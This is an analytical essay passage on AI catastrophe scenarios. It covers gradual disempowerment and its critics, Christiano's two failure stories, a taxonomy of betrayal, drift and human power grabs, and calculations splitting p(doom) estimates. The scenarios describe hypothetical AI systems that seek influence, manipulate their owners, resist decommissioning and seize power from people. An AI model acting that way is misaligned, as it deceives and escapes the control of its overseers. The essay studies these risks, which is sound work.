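*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that wages could disappear but argues that the money would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from a growing number of copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critic therefore expects extreme inequality among humans, but does not expect all of them to lose power.

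In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people who enter the transition with little savings might be unable to support themselves afterwards. If a few thousand owners kept control and everyone else lost it for good, nearly all humans would be disempowered, even though other humans would hold the power.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the owners would be safe. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee owning the new ones, but it is weaker evidence that power would pass to AI systems, because the entrepreneurs were human.

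People can also legally own capital but have little control over how it is used. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out in an online discussion that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and expects competition to push people into letting AI decide how to use their capital. Another co-author, David Duvenaud, discusses how property rights themselves could erode in *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

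The critic replies that an owner can let an AI system run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. That seems right as long as the owner can withdraw the money and spend it freely. If the AI misleads the owner or refuses to pay, the AI is misaligned, and the argument no longer describes a world in which every AI system does what its owner wants.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

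The critic's other main objection is that truthful AI systems could tell leaders where events were heading. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the most important countries. They will deal with one another repeatedly, and none of them wants to lose everything, so they should be able to cooperate. The process would also be slow enough for people to respond, with millions of AI systems helping to fix remaining flaws in alignment.

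The paper gives two replies. The first is that companies and governments, rather than individuals, build the most capable AI systems, so the systems will probably serve those institutions' goals, which may already differ from what any particular person wants. The second is that people don't always escape a trap they know about. Companies, political factions and countries are all competing with their rivals at the same time, and if cooperation requires large sacrifices, leaders may hand over control even though they can see the danger.

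Another defender of the argument imagines an AI adviser that offers to build a successor that would let its owner beat every rival but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The owner might accept even though the adviser has been honest about the risk. Even asking for advice could become a handicap if AI systems could simulate in seconds a meeting that humans would need hours or weeks to hold.

These replies make it plausible that good advice wouldn't be enough. They are less convincing about why every powerful person would lose, and neither the paper nor the replies describe a concrete sequence of events in which the heads of the leading governments and AI companies all lose.

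Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have historically organised against technologies as well as adopting them, so Jedlička expects the path to branch, reverse or jump. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail. If Jedlička is right, a quiet slide into disempowerment is less likely, but resistance to AI could itself lead to major conflict.

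### Christiano's two accounts of failure

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two catastrophes, and AI turns on people in only one of them.

In the first, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, so an automated police force might suppress complaints. People notice such problems and improve the measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. Legal owners could therefore lose control without losing their property, though this depends on advisers that aren't well aligned.

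In the second scenario, training also produces AI systems that seek influence. They do well in training because good work tends to earn them more influence, and at first they gain it by being useful. Later, an automated company might "take the money and run", or a police system might seize resources and resist attempts to decommission it. These systems acquire resources and persist autonomously, but only late in the scenario and by using positions that people gave them.

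Christiano thinks the decisive moment would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when many systems could stop cooperating at once. It might also come without a visible disaster. Generals could give an order and find that an automated army ignores it.

In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he compared the handover to hiring 100 billion employees. Once they were doing nearly all the world's work, people would have to rely on them, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. An AI system in that position wouldn't need secret copies to survive.

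### Which cases a p(doom) figure counts

Three kinds of catastrophe can follow when people give AI a great deal of power:

- **Betrayal.** AI systems receive power with permission and later use it against people, as in *AI 2027* and Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems.
- **Drift.** AI systems receive power and never turn on anyone, but people permanently lose control because institutions no longer need them or pursue the wrong measures.
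- **Human power grab.** A person or small group uses AI systems that follow orders, such as an automated army, to seize power permanently.

The estimates differ in which of these they include.

| Estimate | Betrayal | Drift | Human power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 5% | Yes, if it meets his premises | No | No |
| AI researchers' general question | Yes | Yes, if disempowerment is severe and permanent | Arguably, since some humans keep power |
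| Adversarial collaboration | Only with extinction or a very long collapse | Same | Same |
| Christiano's "AI takeover" | Yes | Yes, if the AI systems don't care much about helping people | No |

A p(doom) figure normally includes betrayal, at least if enough people die or lose control. Whether it includes drift depends on how broadly the forecaster defines the outcome and its cause. Human power grabs are the easiest to leave out, because many people consider them misuse and estimate them separately, if at all.

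Betrayal and drift can also be hard to tell apart. A police system that hides complaints might be pursuing a badly chosen target or protecting its own position, and Christiano doesn't think there is a clean line between the two.

### Christiano's probabilities in 2023

In 2023 Christiano published one of the few sets of estimates that separate AI takeover from other bad futures. He defined takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care much about helping us. The estimates cover roughly the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so they have no fixed dates.

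| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

Christiano considered these 2023 estimates rough guesses. He said readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that his answer could be 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job.

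He also wouldn't have described all of the 46% as risk "from AI". A war fought with weapons that AI helped invent could kill most people soon after powerful AI arrives, and he would attribute those deaths to rapid technological change. A person with the same beliefs could therefore report a p(doom) of 22% or 46%.

Journalists mostly reported Paul Christiano's narrower kind of estimate, the chance of a deadly AI takeover. In 2023, Futurism quoted him as giving perhaps a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die. His published estimates put the chance of any AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that a takeover kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI being built at 11%.

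### Bounds on the part that needs autonomous acquisition

These numbers allow a rough calculation of the share of risk passing through autonomous resource acquisition, meaning the probability that the step occurred given that the catastrophe did. Assume for now that unauthorised acquisition matters only if it leads to an AI takeover. Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, so the share can't be more than

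22 ÷ 46 ≈ 48%

It could be as low as zero, because every takeover Christiano had in mind might have happened with power that people granted. The upper limit also depends on which outcome counts as doom:

| Outcome | Total | Part from takeover | Largest possible share through acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 22 points | 100% |
| Most humans die | 20% | 11 points | 55% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% | 22 points | 48% |

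Without the assumption about takeover, even the last two limits would rise to 100%, because AI agents might steal some money before an unrelated war kills most people.

To get a single figure, we have to divide the 22 points ourselves. The division below is invented.

| How the takeover happens | Points | Counts as acquisition, strictly defined | Counts if misuse of granted power is included |
|---|---|---|---|
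| AI systems need resources that nobody authorised | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems turn granted power on people | 11 | No | Yes |
| People hand over control and the AI systems never turn on them | 5 | No | No |
| **Share of the 46 points** | | **13%** | **37%** |

Including misuse of granted power nearly triples the share, even though the forecaster's predictions stay the same. There is some case for the wider definition, since an executive who empties the company's account has stolen the money even though the company granted access to it. But the wider definition makes the step much harder to test, because an AI agent that can't pay for a single server could still betray a government that has put it in charge of an army.

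The first row includes only takeovers in which the AI systems need the extra resources to win. A system that has already turned an army against its government will probably also take over the banks, but by then people have lost. If the row included such later seizures, nearly every betrayal would involve autonomous acquisition, and the two shares would be almost the same.

The wider definition doesn't necessarily cover all 22 points either. Christiano defines takeover by who governs in the end and whether they care about people, so it includes worlds in which people willingly handed everything to indifferent machines. If every takeover required at least one betrayal, the share under the wider definition would be exactly 48%.

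In the invented division, stopping AI systems from ever gaining unauthorised resources would remove at most 6 of the 46 points, and probably fewer, because some of the systems would wait for people to give them power instead. Christiano's total also includes 24 points from the 78% of worlds without a takeover, so the risk in those worlds is about 31%. If we prevented every takeover and the worlds we spared were equally risky, the total would fall from 46% to about 31%, rather than 24%.

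### More recent splits

Later estimates that separate these routes are rougher, and they disagree about which one matters most.

Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an "additional 50%" chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years between 2030 and 2040. Other risks can add at most another 50 points, so takeovers that depend on stolen resources account for at most half of Critch's total, assuming the gradual handover doesn't require any.

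Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even if humanity survives the other threats. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that he knows of no good proposed solution.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives drift a much smaller share of the risk, guessing that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If that means ten times less likely than each of them, drift with alignment solved makes up about 5% of the combined risk of all three. If it means ten times less likely than both together, the share is about 9%. The guess doesn't divide the rest between human power grabs and misaligned AI, so it puts no useful limit on the share from autonomous acquisition.

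One commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and about 10% on a direct takeover by scheming AI systems, after allowing for safety measures. If the two don't overlap, takeover makes up 20% of the total, so autonomous resource acquisition can account for at most that share. However, people have sometimes recovered democracy after losing it, and a temporary loss wouldn't count towards p(doom). If only a quarter of the 40% turned out to be permanent, the limit would rise to 50%.
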